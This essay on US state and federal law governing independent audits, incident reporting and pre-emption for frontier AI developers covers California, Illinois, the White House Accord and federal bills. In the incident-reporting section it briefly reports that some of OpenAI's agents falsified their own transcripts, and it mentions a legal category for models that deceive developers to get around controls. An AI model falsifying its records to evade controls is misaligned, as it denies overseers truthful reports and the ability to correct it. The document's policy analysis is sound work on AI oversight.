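Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as a disclosure and reporting law. Large developers must say in their transparency reports how much outside evaluators were involved, but they can truthfully say that none were.

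SB 813, signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls this a "voluntary flexible framework". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit. It does give companies one incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

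From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Their reports must list anything they couldn't assess and any important gaps in their access. Evaluators have been asking for this kind of openness about limits, but AB 1405 requires auditors to give this information only to the company.

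### The Illinois audit in practice

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes much further, but it leaves the company a good deal of control. Each large frontier developer picks and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials she reasonably needs, unredacted. To protect its secrets, the company may make her read them on its premises, restrict her notes and bind her to confidentiality.

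Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The law does not give the auditor a right to add her own view, the way METR did in its redaction statements.

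The state may not see the missing parts either. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the company must give the audit report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, but the statute entitles them only to a redacted version, even when they ask for access. Unlike section 10A, the law doesn't require the auditor to tell the state anything. The company can also hire a different auditor the next year, so a blunt auditor still risks not being rehired.

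The audit mostly tests whether the company follows its own published framework. If the company had promised in the framework to run the test that Ines found missing, the auditor would have to describe the omission unless it was immaterial, and the public would read about it after the next yearly audit. If the framework didn't mention the test, the report might never mention it. Still, the law fills a gap left by OpenAI's four embedded assessments.

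Incident reports are due sooner but cover less. Illinois developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California normally allows 15 days. Both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. Illinois will publish its first anonymous summary of them by January 2029.

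These laws probably wouldn't have forced OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the think tank IAPS, concludes that the attack fell below the states' thresholds, and that a report would have contained little more than a summary anyway. Most of the incident categories in the Illinois law require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents did falsify their own transcripts, so a regulator could argue that this category applied, but OpenAI could reply that the behaviour didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

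### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord required no legislation. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

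Trump described the accord as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that showed its auditor too little, or replaced her after a bad report, would not break any law. In Illinois, though, the Attorney General could seek a penalty if a company withheld materials its auditor needed. The accord may still help evaluators gain access, since OpenAI cited it when it announced its November assessments.

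### Federal bills

Congress could replace the state duties before the first Illinois audit. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require an annual independent compliance audit, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). According to BillTrack50, the very largest developers would also face continuing assessments by licensed evaluators, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

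As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described an earlier House proposal that limited this override of state law, known as pre-emption, to three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, still thought that was too long, saying that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

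Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both houses from January, which should help her, but neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

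Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess AI companies, which could pay them directly. If an evaluator found an "imminent" risk of one of the listed catastrophes, the findings would have to reach the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. As with section 10A, the company couldn't keep the finding to itself. But a company could easily argue that a danger like the one Priya found, with a 5% chance of misuse, isn't imminent.

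The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers group 80,000 Hours, objected that this would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York, while making it very hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that pre-emption should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard. He promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quoted the reply and denied that the draft set such a standard. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the article on AI whistleblowers, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US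 lawmakers*.

The administration has tried to weaken state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a statement that federal rules override some of them. Butler argues that neither the president nor the commission has that power.

### Capture and leaks

Regulators can grow too close to the companies they oversee. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for an AI company or may want to. The NTSB has a similar problem because it relies on manufacturers' engineers. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), the research organisation RAND warned that parties who expect lawsuits have a reason to steer an investigation. Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest when the company they audit selects and pays them. Fiefia told the same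 panel that Utah's legislators are already considering how to prevent this.

Rules against job offers and against payment by result help a little. Having a regulator assign the auditor would probably help more. Publishing the evidence helps even if the official or auditor is biased, because other experts can then notice when a report is too mild.

A government may also use its access to punish a company it dislikes. The administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and made it suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June. Wiblin accepted that this gave Anthropic a reason to want limits on federal discretion. He suggested that state attorneys general also be allowed to go to court over a dangerous model, so that one hostile or passive official would not control the outcome.

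Leaks are a serious objection to legal access because nobody can take back stolen model weights or a published trade secret. Such access increases the number of people who could leak them, and an agency that collected secrets from every frontier AI company would be an obvious target for spies. But an inspector can learn most of what she needs without taking anything away, so the Illinois rules on notes and on-site reading are sensible. The NTSB's power over trade secrets shows that a legislature can protect them without giving the company the final decision on disclosure.

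### Cost

Good investigations are expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, notes that OpenAI gave METR roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. A public investigator would need its own budget, or its computing would depend on the company it was investigating. California's government operations agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

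These are small sums for companies with revenue above $500 million, and a fee on those companies could cover them. The tech industry makes a larger claim, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure comes from the trade group CCIA and rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for judging the cost of auditing a handful of developers.

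CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, made a better point at the December panel when he said that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure. An expensive audit against a vague standard could reassure people without finding much. Fifty different state standards would also waste the time of the few people able to do audits. Illinois has partly allowed for this, because it can accept compliance with an equivalent federal law if that law also requires independent audits.

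### Companies that would rather not know

A duty to report dangers gives a company a reason not to look for them. Cooley warns that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in their audits. A cautious company might ask its lawyers to commission the most worrying tests so that it could later argue the results were privileged, or it might not run those tests at all.

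Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of a serious fault. If the company tests for the fault and finds it, reporting it and delaying the release costs $50 million, so testing costs $10 million on average. If the company doesn't test, a faulty model has a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs the company $500 million, so not testing costs $5 million on average. The company saves money by not testing, even though an accident could cost other people far more.

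A fine for skipping the test may not change this. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum Illinois penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if the state always caught the company and fined it $3 million, skipping the test would cost $8 million, still less than testing. The law would need larger fines, or regulators who could run the test themselves, as the Commission can.

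A legislature could also reduce what it costs a company to find a fault, much as the FAA does for pilots who report their own mistakes. Federal law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. If similar protection cut the cost of a discovered fault from $50 million to $20 million, testing would cost the company $4 million on average, and it would be better off testing than not.
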